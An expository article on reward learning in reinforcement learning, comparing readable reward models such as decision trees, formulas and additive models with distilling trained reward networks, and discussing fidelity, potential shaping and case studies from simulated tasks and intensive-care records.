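# Fidelity of trees and formulas distilled from neural reward networks

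## Reward networks and the simple models fitted to them

A reward network is a neural network that scores how well an artificial agent behaves. Engineers train one when they cannot write the scoring rule by hand, and the agent learns from its scores. The network's rule is encoded in thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read it from them. Some researchers therefore fit a much smaller model, such as a decision tree or a short formula, to the network's outputs and read that instead. This fitting is called distillation. The small model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs.

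### Policies, returns and rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in steps. At each step it finds the world in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and arrives in a next state *s′*. Those three together make a transition, and a run of transitions makes a trajectory. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each transition a number, and the return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory, with later ones usually counting for less:

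return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats.

In one example task, an agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top from falling. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) set the reward at 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and at 0 otherwise. Their episodes last 200 steps, so a perfect agent collects an undiscounted total of 200.

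That rule is the true reward for the task, and it fits in a sentence. For most tasks that people care about, the true reward can't be stated in a sentence. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Anyone can recognise a scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensors.

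### How a reward network learns

The simplest training method is regression. Someone supplies transitions labelled with the correct reward, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks this way on transitions from an expert policy, with labels taken from the true reward. Some of their networks learned a rule quite unlike the true one, even though, as they point out, one would expect clean labels to give better results than noisy human judgements. Regression also needs a source of reward labels, which the egg case lacks.

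Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare instead. Their method shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person says which is better. To learn from the answers, the network needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write S₁ and S₂ for the sums of the network's rewards over the two clips. Then

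P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

If the first clip's rewards total 3 and the second's total 2, the model gives a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals, just as the predicted result of a chess game depends only on the gap in Elo points. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. When the person prefers one clip, the loss for that comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to that choice. For the tasks on which Christiano and colleagues used real people, hundreds or thousands of comparisons were enough, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

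The formula is an idealisation. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) divide the difference in sums by a temperature, with a higher temperature representing a less consistent judge. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as a standard assumption and also presents a method for noise-free preferences.

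Comparisons also do not fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices do not change. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the network's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. Demonstrations determine the reward even less, since many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour.

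### Trees, formulas and sparse linear models

Even a simple task like balancing a pole on a cart can involve a large network. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports one with 38,531 trainable parameters, though it estimated the value of actions, not rewards. Readable alternatives can be as short as three lines. The ones below are made up for illustration.

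A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a leaf that holds a number:

```
if |pole angle| > 12 degrees:      reward 0
else if |cart position| > 2.4:     reward 0
else:                              reward 1
```

Each path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule. A tree of this type divides the input space into boxes and assigns the same reward to every input in a box. Bewley and colleagues, who learned such trees for aircraft-handling tasks, consider a tree with about 20 leaves small enough for a person to understand as a whole.

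A symbolic formula combines the inputs with arithmetic and logical operations:

```
a = 1 − (pole angle / 12)²
b = 1 − (cart position / 2.4)²
reward = min(a, b)
```

This reward is positive exactly when both quantities are within their limits and, unlike the tree, rises smoothly towards the centre. Symbolic regression is the search for a short expression that fits a set of data. Petersen and Mundhenk (2019) use a large neural network for this search in *Deep symbolic regression*. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a gradient-free search to rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses the formulas as conditions in a small state machine, so the reward can depend on earlier events.

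A sparse linear model is a weighted sum in which most weights are zero:

```
reward = 1.0
         − 0.06 × |pole angle|
         − 0.10 × |cart position|
```

The cart's speed and the pole's speed have weight zero, so they drop out. The linear model is the easiest of the three to read but the least able to express the task, because a sum lets one quantity make up for another. It gives 0.5 to an upright pole on a cart 5 units from the centre and 0.4 to a pole leaning 10 degrees on a centred cart, while the true rewards are 0 and 1. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still adopts linear rewards, partly because they are readable, and cites an old argument by Ng and Russell that the features can carry whatever nonlinearity the task needs. The argument holds for this example, since a feature equal to 1 when both limits hold would fix it, but someone has to think of that feature.

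The inputs can be concepts that people can name and annotate, as well as physical measurements. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) scores written responses using concepts such as helpfulness and correctness.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Three functions are involved. The true reward scores behaviour as the people concerned would want. The reward network is trained on data to predict the true reward. The surrogate is fitted to reproduce the network, and its only information about the true reward comes from the network's outputs.

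Accuracy measures how well a model, whether network or surrogate, matches the true reward or human labels, while fidelity measures how well the surrogate matches the network. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, make the same distinction for machine learning in general: the two can use identical scoring formulas, but fidelity treats the black box's output as the right answer. Outside test problems, nobody has the true reward to compare against, whereas anyone with access to the network can query it on as many states as they like. People can therefore measure fidelity, and may be tempted to use it as a substitute for accuracy.

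A learned reward can differ greatly from the true reward, as Kalra and Brown's cart-and-pole experiment shows. They gathered trajectories from an agent acting at random and labelled preferences between pairs of them using the true reward. The pole nearly always fell long before the cart could leave the permitted range, so the data contained little evidence that the cart's position mattered. Agents trained on a network fitted to these preferences earned 156.3 on average from the usual starting position. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted range, they earned 20.7, compared with 172.0 for agents trained on the true reward.

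An imaginary network with the extreme form of this error gives a reward of 1 whenever the pole is upright, regardless of the cart's position. An auditor tests it on 100 states. The pole is upright in 75 of them, with the cart within bounds in 60 and out of bounds in 15. The pole has fallen in the other 25, with the cart within bounds in 20 and out of bounds in 5. The auditor has two candidate surrogate trees, one that splits on the angle alone and one that splits on both angle and position.

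| Model | Agreement with the network (fidelity) | Agreement with the true reward (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward network | – | 85% |
| Tree with angle only | 100% | 85% |
| Tree with angle and position | 85% | 100% |

The angle-only tree matches the network perfectly, even though it describes the task poorly. An auditor who reads it will notice within seconds that the cart's position is missing, and can stop the training run. The other tree looks like a good reward function, so an auditor who trusts it will approve a network that doesn't penalize the cart for going out of bounds. An honest fitting procedure could easily produce such a tree. If every out-of-bounds cart in the fitting sample also had a fallen pole, a tree that split on position would still match the network on the whole sample.

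The percentages depend on the test states, or reference distribution. Without the 20 out-of-bounds states, both trees score 100% in both columns, and the network scores 100% on accuracy.

An unfaithful surrogate can also make a model look worse than it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score of reoffending risk used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, the linear model tracked the scores using an input that COMPAS does not use. The argument also applies to reward models, because even a very close match in outputs does not establish that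 two models use the same inputs.

### Potential shaping

So far, comparing two rewards has meant comparing their values state by state. For reward functions this can mislead badly, because very different values can call for the same behaviour. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is the potential. This rewards the agent for moving to a state of higher potential and penalizes it for moving to a lower one. When the discounted extra terms are summed along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, which is discounted by one more factor of γ. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term vanishes in an infinite discounted run, and also in a finite episode if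 the potential of final states is set to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor. They also cite Ng, Harada and Russell's result that any added term other than shaping changes which policies are optimal for at least one combination of reward and environment.

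If the potential for the cart and pole is minus the pole's angle from upright in degrees, and γ is 0.99, a step that brings the pole from 10 degrees to 8 earns 3.08 instead of the original 1, and the reverse step earns −0.90 instead of 1. The three-line tree reproduced the original reward exactly. The new reward varies with the angles before and after the step, and because each leaf of a tree outputs a constant, a tree would need a great many leaves to follow it, although the best way to balance the pole has not changed.

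In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) used a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. Shaping made a picture of the reward hard to understand, but searching for the sparsest or smoothest equivalent reward recovered something close to the original. They contrast this search with fitting a simple model, which will usually not be equivalent to the reward it summarises. When they applied the search to rewards learned from preferences, much of the complexity remained. They conclude that those networks had learned something other than a shaped copy of the true reward. Shaping therefore explains some of the complexity in a reward network, and real error explains some of the rest.

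Small differences in value can also mislead. Michaud and colleagues observe that swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes the numbers only slightly but can substantially change the policy. Whether a difference matters may also depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues built two grid rewards that share an optimal policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour around a heavy penalty. A measure of fidelity for rewards has to account for all of this, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) accordingly treats invariance to shaping as crucial for direct comparison.

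### Build, distil or examine

Researchers who want to know what a learned reward pays for have taken three courses.

One option is to make the reward interpretable by design, by training the tree, formula or sparse model directly on the human data. The agent then receives the same reward that people read. Rudin recommends this approach for high-stakes machine learning in general, arguing that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Bewley and colleagues, and Kalra and Brown, have tried it with reward trees.

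Another approach is to keep the network, with any accuracy it gains from its size, and distil it into a simpler surrogate that people can inspect. According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos fitted decision trees to reward functions in 2019. Kalra and Brown list distilling reward networks with known faults as future work.

The remaining option is to examine the reward network directly, using hand-made test cases and maps that show which inputs affect its output. Michaud and colleagues prefer this approach because a reward network may have failures that a simplified model does not capture.

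Much of the disagreement is about facts. It is unclear how much accuracy a readable reward gives up on hard tasks, and by which measure and on which states a surrogate should count as faithful. It is also unclear whether a surrogate still agrees with the network once an agent has optimised the reward and reached states that nobody sampled. If it does, one could train the agent on the surrogate and discard the network. Other open questions are whether a small model leaves out the features an auditor is looking for, those that merely accompany reward in the training data, and whether people who read such a model correctly understand what the agent will do. Few published experiments distil a reward network and then optimise against it, so part of the evidence has to come from surrogates of policies and from theory.

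## The case for building a readable reward from the start

Rudin bases her case for readable models on the point that an explanation matching a black box on every input could replace it. If people still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and its readers can't tell which cases those are. In her view, they can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box. They also have two models to debug when something goes wrong.

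Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped more, because it let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions. In criminal justice, three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problem may require a black box, but says she has not encountered one. All of these cases concern prediction, though, and none involves a reward.

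The same errors can do more harm in a reward. A loan-scoring model scores whoever applies, so an explanation that is 90% faithful misdescribes about a tenth of its decisions. An agent in training, however, seeks out the states with the highest reward. If the network wrongly gives its highest rewards to a few odd states and a simple explanation misses them, the agent can spend most of its time in the tenth that the explanation gets wrong. Bewley and colleagues argue that an unreadable objective is worse than an unreadable learning algorithm, because people who can't read the objective have almost no way to trace the source of the agent's behaviour. They therefore train the agent on the same tree that people read, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

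### Trees grown from preferences

As far as they knew, Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, were the first to make a learned reward readable by restricting its form. Their method gives each trajectory a single score, higher for trajectories that people preferred more often, and divides the score equally among the trajectory's steps. The reward of a leaf is the average share of the steps that land in it:

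leaf reward = (sum of the shares of all steps in the leaf) / (number of steps in the leaf)

If eight steps in a leaf come from a trajectory worth 1 per step and two come from a trajectory worth 0, the leaf's reward is the average, 0.8. The tree grows one yes-or-no split at a time. Bewley and Lecue choose the split that makes the per-step values within each leaf most alike, while the later version by Bewley and colleagues chooses the split that corrects the largest number of wrongly predicted preferences. The algorithm then prunes the tree, weighing errors against the number of leaves.

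Giving every step an equal share of the credit is crude, since each step gets some credit for whatever else happened in its trajectory. Bewley and Lecue saw this effect in rewards learned from 62 people's preferences on four simulated tasks. Two of the rewards worked well and two did not. One of the failures was on a task where the agent had to drive a car to a goal. The tree correctly gave its highest reward for being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor along the car's starting line and rewarded facing away from the goal. In the training data the car always started facing right, and it reached the goal most easily when the goal was also on the right, so most successful drives went straight and stayed in the corridor. Some of the trained agents' drives reached the goal, and others just kept to the corridor. Bewley and Lecue could explain the failure from the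 tree, but they looked for the explanation only after the agents had gone wrong.

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three tasks in an aircraft simulator: flying in formation with another jet (Follow), keeping it at a set distance as it turns (Chase), and landing. A program with access to the true reward supplied 1,000 preferences per run. To score a learned reward, they measured how much true return an agent lost by training on it, as a fraction of what a random policy would lose. Over ten runs, the median loss with the better trees was 12% on Follow, 4% on Chase and 5% on landing. With the networks, it was 0%, −3% and 1.4%. A negative loss means that the agent did better when trained on the learned reward than on the true one, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

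Agents trained with the trees therefore performed worse than those trained with the networks on every task. The gap was largest on Follow, which has the simplest true reward, a linear function that a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, but with only three tasks they treat this as a hypothesis. On Follow and landing, the trees predicted the preferences better than the networks did but still produced worse agents, so accuracy on preferences was a poor guide to the quality of the policy. Both kinds of model still worked with a quarter of the data and with error rates of up to about 20% in the preferences. However, all the preferences were synthetic, and Bewley and colleagues had not yet tried the aircraft tasks with real people.

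The benefit of readability is clearest in the best tree for Chase, which has 17 leaves. The tree includes the altitude threshold of 50, below which the true reward turns sharply negative. It misses the ideal distance to the other jet, which is 20, because the lowest distance in any of its splits is 43.3. It also splits on quantities that don't affect the true reward. One leaf gives a high reward to a state where the other jet is far away, and Bewley and colleagues traced this to a single time step from one of the best trajectories in the data. They know of no method that could extract such a compact account from a network. However, they had the true reward printed beside the tree when they read it.

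### Trees with soft branches

These trees need inputs that are already meaningful, such as altitude or distance. A split on the brightness of one pixel would not be a useful way to describe a picture. Kalra and Brown wanted trees that could learn from images by gradient descent, as networks do. Ordinary splits don't allow this, because a small change in a split's threshold usually has no effect on the tree's output and occasionally makes it jump.

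They replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability. At each internal node,

P(left) = σ(β(w·x + b))

where x is the input, w holds one weight for each of its components, b shifts the threshold, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the decision sharper. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end, and the reward is the average over all the leaves:

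soft reward = Σ P(leaf) × (reward at that leaf)

A leaf can be one of two kinds. For a class leaf, the user lists the permitted rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. For an interpolated leaf, the user gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a value between them. Training fits all the weights at once to pairwise preferences, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

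A soft reward mixes every leaf in the tree, so nobody can trace it to a few decisions. Kalra and Brown therefore define a second output, the argmax output, which follows the most probable path and returns only the reward of the leaf at its end. They trained agents on each output and compared them with agents trained on a neural network's reward.

| Test | Soft output | Single path | Neural network |
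|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, usual start (mean return, out of 200) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Cart and pole, start at the edge of the track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| Grid of digits 0–3 (share of optimal return) | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Grid of digits 0–9 (share of optimal return) | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Digits 0–9, held-out preferences predicted correctly | 90.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% |

The cart-and-pole tree takes two inputs, the pole's angle and the cart's position, and has three internal nodes and four class leaves. Kalra and Brown mapped each node's routing probability over the two inputs. The probabilities depend mostly on the angle, and no boundary appears at the limit of the cart's range. So the tree had the same fault as the network, and agents trained on it also failed at the edge of the track. A few lucky runs raised the network's average there to 20.7, but over the middle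 half of the runs all three rewards scored between 7.9 and 8.8, so the higher average doesn't show that the network was better at the edge. Three of the ten agents trained on the network appear to have lost skills they had already learned, so its score of 156.3 from the usual start doesn't show that it was a worse reward either.

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because agents that begin from the usual start perform well and give no sign that the reward is wrong. With the tree, people can find the fault before any agent trains. This is an advantage, but Kalra and Brown knew the true reward and knew that their data didn't cover all of it. Someone without that knowledge would have to notice that a boundary was missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong one.

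In the second set of tests, each square of a grid shows a handwritten digit, and the reward is the digit's value. With digits 0 to 3, a tree with four interpolated leaves was readable. One node separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke in the middle of the image, and another separated 0s from 3s. Class leaves did much worse, with 71.7% of the optimal return, because each leaf's most likely reward was 0 or 3. With digits 0 to 9, agents trained on the soft output of a four-level tree did almost as well as those trained on the network, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how the tree sorted the digits.

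The last tests used two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, where the input is a stack of four video frames. Here each node contains a small convolutional network rather than a rule that people can read, so Kalra and Brown looked at the frames that each node was most and least likely to send left. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many bricks missing, while the true reward comes from hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, it gave zero reward to the yellow flash that marks a destroyed enemy, apparently because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained on the tree's reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural network's reward did the same, but nobody could have predicted this by inspecting the network.

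The Atari trees gave mixed results as training rewards. Kalra and Brown tried both outputs, with and without a penalty that pushes each node to send half the frames each way. On Breakout, the best tree version had a higher mean score than the network, 83.5 against 58.3. But its standard deviation over ten seeds was 130.9, and every tree version on both games had a standard deviation larger than its mean. Averages over the middle half of the runs are less sensitive to a few extreme scores, and by this measure the network did better than every tree. It scored 48.9 on Breakout and 254.9 on Beam Rider, against 29.3 and 94.9 for the best trees. Kalra and Brown conclude that the soft output trains the best agents. The best tree version in each game did use the soft output, but the scores vary so much that this is weak evidence.

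### A fidelity gap inside the readable model

If agents optimise the soft output and people read only the single most probable path, people see an approximation of the reward that the agents optimise. Suppose a tree has four leaves with rewards 3, 0, 0 and 0, and some state reaches them with probabilities 0.33, 0.22, 0.225 and 0.225. The most probable path leads to the first leaf, so a reader sees a reward of 3, but the agent receives 0.33 × 3, or about 1.

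A reward model that is interpretable by design can still need a fidelity test. In the digit results, the soft output, which is the reward the agent optimises, predicted 90.8% of the preferences correctly on 25,000 held-out pairs of trajectories. The single readable path predicted 81.8% correctly on the same pairs. The two must therefore disagree on at least 9% of the pairs. That means they agree on at most 91%, which is about the level Rudin considers too low to trust.

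Engineers can close the gap by training the agent on the single path as well. This did not lower the return on the cart and pole, but it lowered it by 4.4 points on the digits 0 to 9. Kalra and Brown think that it hurts on harder tasks because the reward becomes too sparse, with large regions of states receiving the same value and giving the agent little guidance on which way to move. The gap also shrinks when the soft tree makes nearly hard decisions. This happened with class leaves on the smaller grid, where the two outputs were almost the same, but those trees earned only 71.7%. Bewley and colleagues' trees have no such gap because every state falls into exactly one leaf, but they lose performance on the aircraft tasks and need meaningful inputs.

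### Rewards learned from intensive-care records

Readable rewards suit medicine because experts can check them and an agent can't be allowed to experiment on patients. Two groups have used records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, to infer what doctors aim for when they treat low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Both used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a classifier learns to tell the doctors' treatments from those of an artificial policy. The classifier's output becomes the reward, and the policy trains on it until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

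Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, split the reward into a readable part, which depends only on the patient's state, and a shaping term. The policy trains on both, but doctors read only the first. Not showing doctors the shaping term should be harmless, as long as it is potential shaping. The readable part sorts each of five measurements (blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into low, medium and high, and assigns a reward to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A penalty on the weights left about 73 combinations with a reward large enough to matter.

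The resulting policy chose the same treatment as the doctors in 64.4% of held-out decisions, compared with 71.1% with a neural reward. The readable reward had both a simpler form and fewer inputs, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Each further measurement would have tripled the number of combinations, so Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used only the five they chose with clinicians.

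They also fitted an ordinary decision tree with 243 leaves to the neural reward. With rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, its typical error was 0.8. Always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1, so the tree had captured little. They take this as a sign that the neural reward was more complex and less smooth than the readable one. This is one of the few published attempts to distil a reward network, and its result supports building the readable reward directly. However, the test used only one tree and compared raw reward values, which would count harmless shaping as error.

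A practising intensivist then reviewed the readable reward. The highest and lowest rewards matched his own goals, with high blood pressure and urine output scoring well. The intermediate rewards were less convincing, and in places the model penalised creatinine levels more than blood pressure, although these treatments do little to change creatinine. The intermediate rewards also changed order when Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez repeated the training, while the highest and lowest stayed stable. The intensivist did not review the neural reward, because there was no clear way to summarise it.

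Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, avoided the explosion of combinations by adding up one curve per measurement:

reward = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Doctors can read such an additive model one curve at a time. It handled 29 changing measurements. Chang and colleagues applied it to the patient's predicted next state because they reasoned that doctors choose treatments for their expected results. The resulting policy matched 74.7% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 74.4% with a neural reward and 74.8% with a linear one.

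Making the reward readable did not lower these scores, but the scores are little evidence of whether the reward is sound. The linear reward scored as well as the others even though it rewarded high lactate and deeper coma, both bad signs, and its policy never prescribed vasopressors. Most of the agreement came from a training term that kept the policy close to a direct imitation of the doctors. Without that term, agreement fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Chang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the scores, and argue that experts need to be able to audit the reward itself when nobody can test a policy in the real world.

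The additive model did well in the audit. Its curve for average blood pressure rises above 65 and falls after 100, in line with the normal range. Some of its errors are just as easy to see. It gives a high reward to a systolic pressure of 200, and to a heart rate of 20, which is probably too low to deserve one. A doctor looking at those curves would object at once, and an engineer could correct the curves before any agent trained on them.

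### Missing inputs and deep trees

Critics of Rudin's position mostly dispute how far it extends. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies to her that readable models cannot adequately capture many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The experiments on rewards support the first point for raw inputs, since readable rewards fell behind neural ones on video frames but came close when the inputs were angles, distances or laboratory values. Rudin draws roughly the same boundary. The second point is harder to apply to rewards, because judging average results requires a measure of a good result, and people usually learn a reward when they cannot write that measure down.

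The data may lack meaningful inputs. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that doctors act on factors missing from the records. A neural reward trained on the same records would lack them too, but a network can take in scans or free text that nobody has turned into named quantities. Chang and colleagues expect additive models to work poorly on images, where the meaning lies in combinations of inputs. People can supply the missing quantities by hand, but *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* describes labelling every concept for every pair of written answers as expensive and infeasible. Its method collects only the labels predicted to be most informative.

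Size is the other limit, and the number of leaves is a poor measure of it. Bewley and colleagues regard a tree with about 20 leaves as readable, while Kalra and Brown struggled to read one with 16. Each split in the aircraft trees tests one named quantity, whereas each node in the digit tree uses a weighted sum of 784 pixels.

Even a small tree can mislead someone who reads it by eye. In the three-line tree for the cart and pole, a state with an upright pole and the cart 3 units from the centre passes the angle test, fails the position test and gets a reward of 0. Someone following that path would report both the angle and the position as the reason, but the angle is irrelevant because a cart that far out gets 0 at any angle. *No silver bullet* shows that explanations found by inspection can contain any number of redundant conditions, and argues that interpretable models therefore need computed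 explanations just as black boxes do. For decision trees and decision lists, a program can efficiently find an explanation with no redundant conditions, and that explanation is exactly true of the model.

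## The case for distilling a trained network into a tree or formula

Anyone who builds a readable reward has to choose its form before training begins, and that choice often lowers performance. On the three aircraft tasks of Bewley and colleagues, agents trained on trees did worse than agents trained on neural networks. Distillation avoids this loss because the agent still trains on the network, so errors in the surrogate can mislead its readers but don't change what the agent learns.

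An engineer can also use a trained network to label a million transitions without asking a person to label any. The network scores each transition separately, whereas a person who compares two clips judges each as a whole, and the learning method has to estimate how much each moment contributed. Bewley and Lecue's method estimated this poorly on the driving task. Fitting a tree to a network's outputs doesn't require this step, although the tree inherits the network's own estimates. The gain may be modest. On the grid of digits from 0 to 3, Kalra and Brown found that a tree trained on preferences was about as easy to interpret as one trained on explicit reward labels.

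Distillation also works on a reward model that already exists. An auditor who receives a finished network may have neither the preference data nor the budget to train a readable replacement, but distillation only requires running inputs through the network and recording the outputs. The auditor also doesn't have to train a policy first. Jenner and Gleave point out that judging a reward by training a policy on it is expensive and hard to interpret, because a bad policy may result from either the reward or the training. The auditor would also have to train a separate policy in each new environment to learn how the reward would work there.

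All this is only useful if a small model can approximate the network closely. Michaud and colleagues give a reason to expect more success with rewards than with policies. In an example they borrow from Yudkowsky, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, and he can predict where they will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. The objective is simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, and Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow as agents become more capable. However, a network trained to approximate a simple objective may still be complicated. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's 243-leaf tree captured little of their neural reward for intensive care.

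Rudin's objection was that readers can't tell which cases an imperfect explanation gets wrong. With a reward network, they can at least check the cases they think of. Suppose a tree fitted to a cart-and-pole network never splits on the cart's position. The auditor can hold the pole upright, move the cart from one end of the track to the other, and see whether the network's output changes. If it doesn't, the network ignores position in that situation. This check takes seconds, but it only covers faults that the tree leads the auditor to look for, so any fault the tree leaves out will go unchecked.

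### Fitting a tree to the outputs

The engineer first chooses a reference distribution, the transitions on which to fit the surrogate. These can come from the network's training data, from the runs of some policy, or from uniform sampling over all the values the inputs can take. A small tree has few leaves, and the fitting procedure places most of them where the transitions are concentrated. Random play on the cart and pole rarely reaches the edge of the track, so a tree fitted to it can ignore the edge with almost no increase in error. Uniform sampling covers the edge but also produces states that can never occur, where the network's outputs may be arbitrary. The engineer can mix policy runs with uniform samples, and can refit later on the states that a trained agent visits.

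The surrogate can be given different inputs from the network. A network may take video frames while the simulator also records the position of every object, and a tree over those positions is far easier to read than a tree over pixels. But the tree can describe the network only in terms of its own inputs. In Beam Rider, Kalra and Brown's learned reward reacted to a yellow flash on the screen. A tree over the ships' positions could not have represented the flash, and the flash's effect would have shown up only as unexplained error.

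The engineer then runs the chosen transitions through the network and fits the tree to the results. Here are six made-up outputs for a centred cart:

| Pole angle (degrees) | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reward | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A tree with a single leaf predicts the mean, 0.63, for all six. A regression tree grows by trying every possible split and keeping the one that leaves the smallest total error:

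total error = sum over all transitions of (network's reward − mean of its leaf)²

Without a split, the total is 0.94. A split between 9 and 11 degrees reduces it to 0.35, and a split between 11 and 13 reduces it to 0.02. The tree therefore splits at 12 degrees and predicts 0.905 below that angle and 0.075 above it. The algorithm then repeats the search on each side of the split.

If nothing stops it, the tree will keep growing until each leaf holds a single transition. Pruning removes splits that don't earn their place, by minimising

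total error + λ × (number of leaves)

Another split at 10 degrees would lower the error by about 0.015. This is less than the penalty of λ = 0.02 for each added leaf, so the tree stays at two leaves. A larger λ gives a smaller tree that follows the network less closely.

Finally, the engineer tests the tree on transitions that weren't used to fit it. The network labels these transitions, so the test set can be as large as the engineer likes, whereas in ordinary machine learning held-out data are scarce because people have to label them. The test still covers only the distribution from which its transitions come.

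The split-by-split search is greedy, so it takes the best split at each step even if a worse one would allow better splits later. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that search for the best tree as a whole, and several of the studies it covers report gains of a few percentage points in accuracy on new data. When a small tree fits a reward network badly, then, a better tree of the same size may exist, and the reward may be simpler than the poor fit suggests. The errors of the 243-leaf tree for the intensive-care reward were so large, though, that gains of this size would probably not have made it a good fit.

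Vidal and Ferry's survey of many kinds of model also describes the Rashomon effect, in which models with nearly the same performance rely on different features. Two surrogate trees may likewise reproduce a network equally closely while one splits on altitude and the other on distance. An auditor who fits only one of them will assume the network relies on the same feature. Fitting several trees on different samples shows which splits recur, and the auditor can then query the network directly to settle the splits on which the trees differ.

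### More queries where the data run thin

Each split in a tree divides the data, leaving less for choosing the splits below it. If 10,000 transitions are spread evenly over a tree ten levels deep, each of its 1,024 leaves gets about ten, and a split chosen from ten transitions is close to a guess. Collecting more human labels is expensive, but in distillation the algorithm can generate new inputs that meet every condition on the path to a leaf and label them with the network. For example, if only three sampled transitions have an upright pole and an out-of-bounds cart, the algorithm can generate 500 more and choose the next split from all 503.

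Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN and the model extraction of Bastani and colleagues are the best-known methods of this type, but neither was designed for rewards. In their review of tree models for agents, Bewley and colleagues cite 2018 work by Bastani and colleagues for trees fitted to an agent's policy. They list feature importance, counterfactual probing and simplifying transformations as approaches to explaining a finished reward, and repeat another survey's judgement that explaining rewards is less developed than its neighbouring fields.

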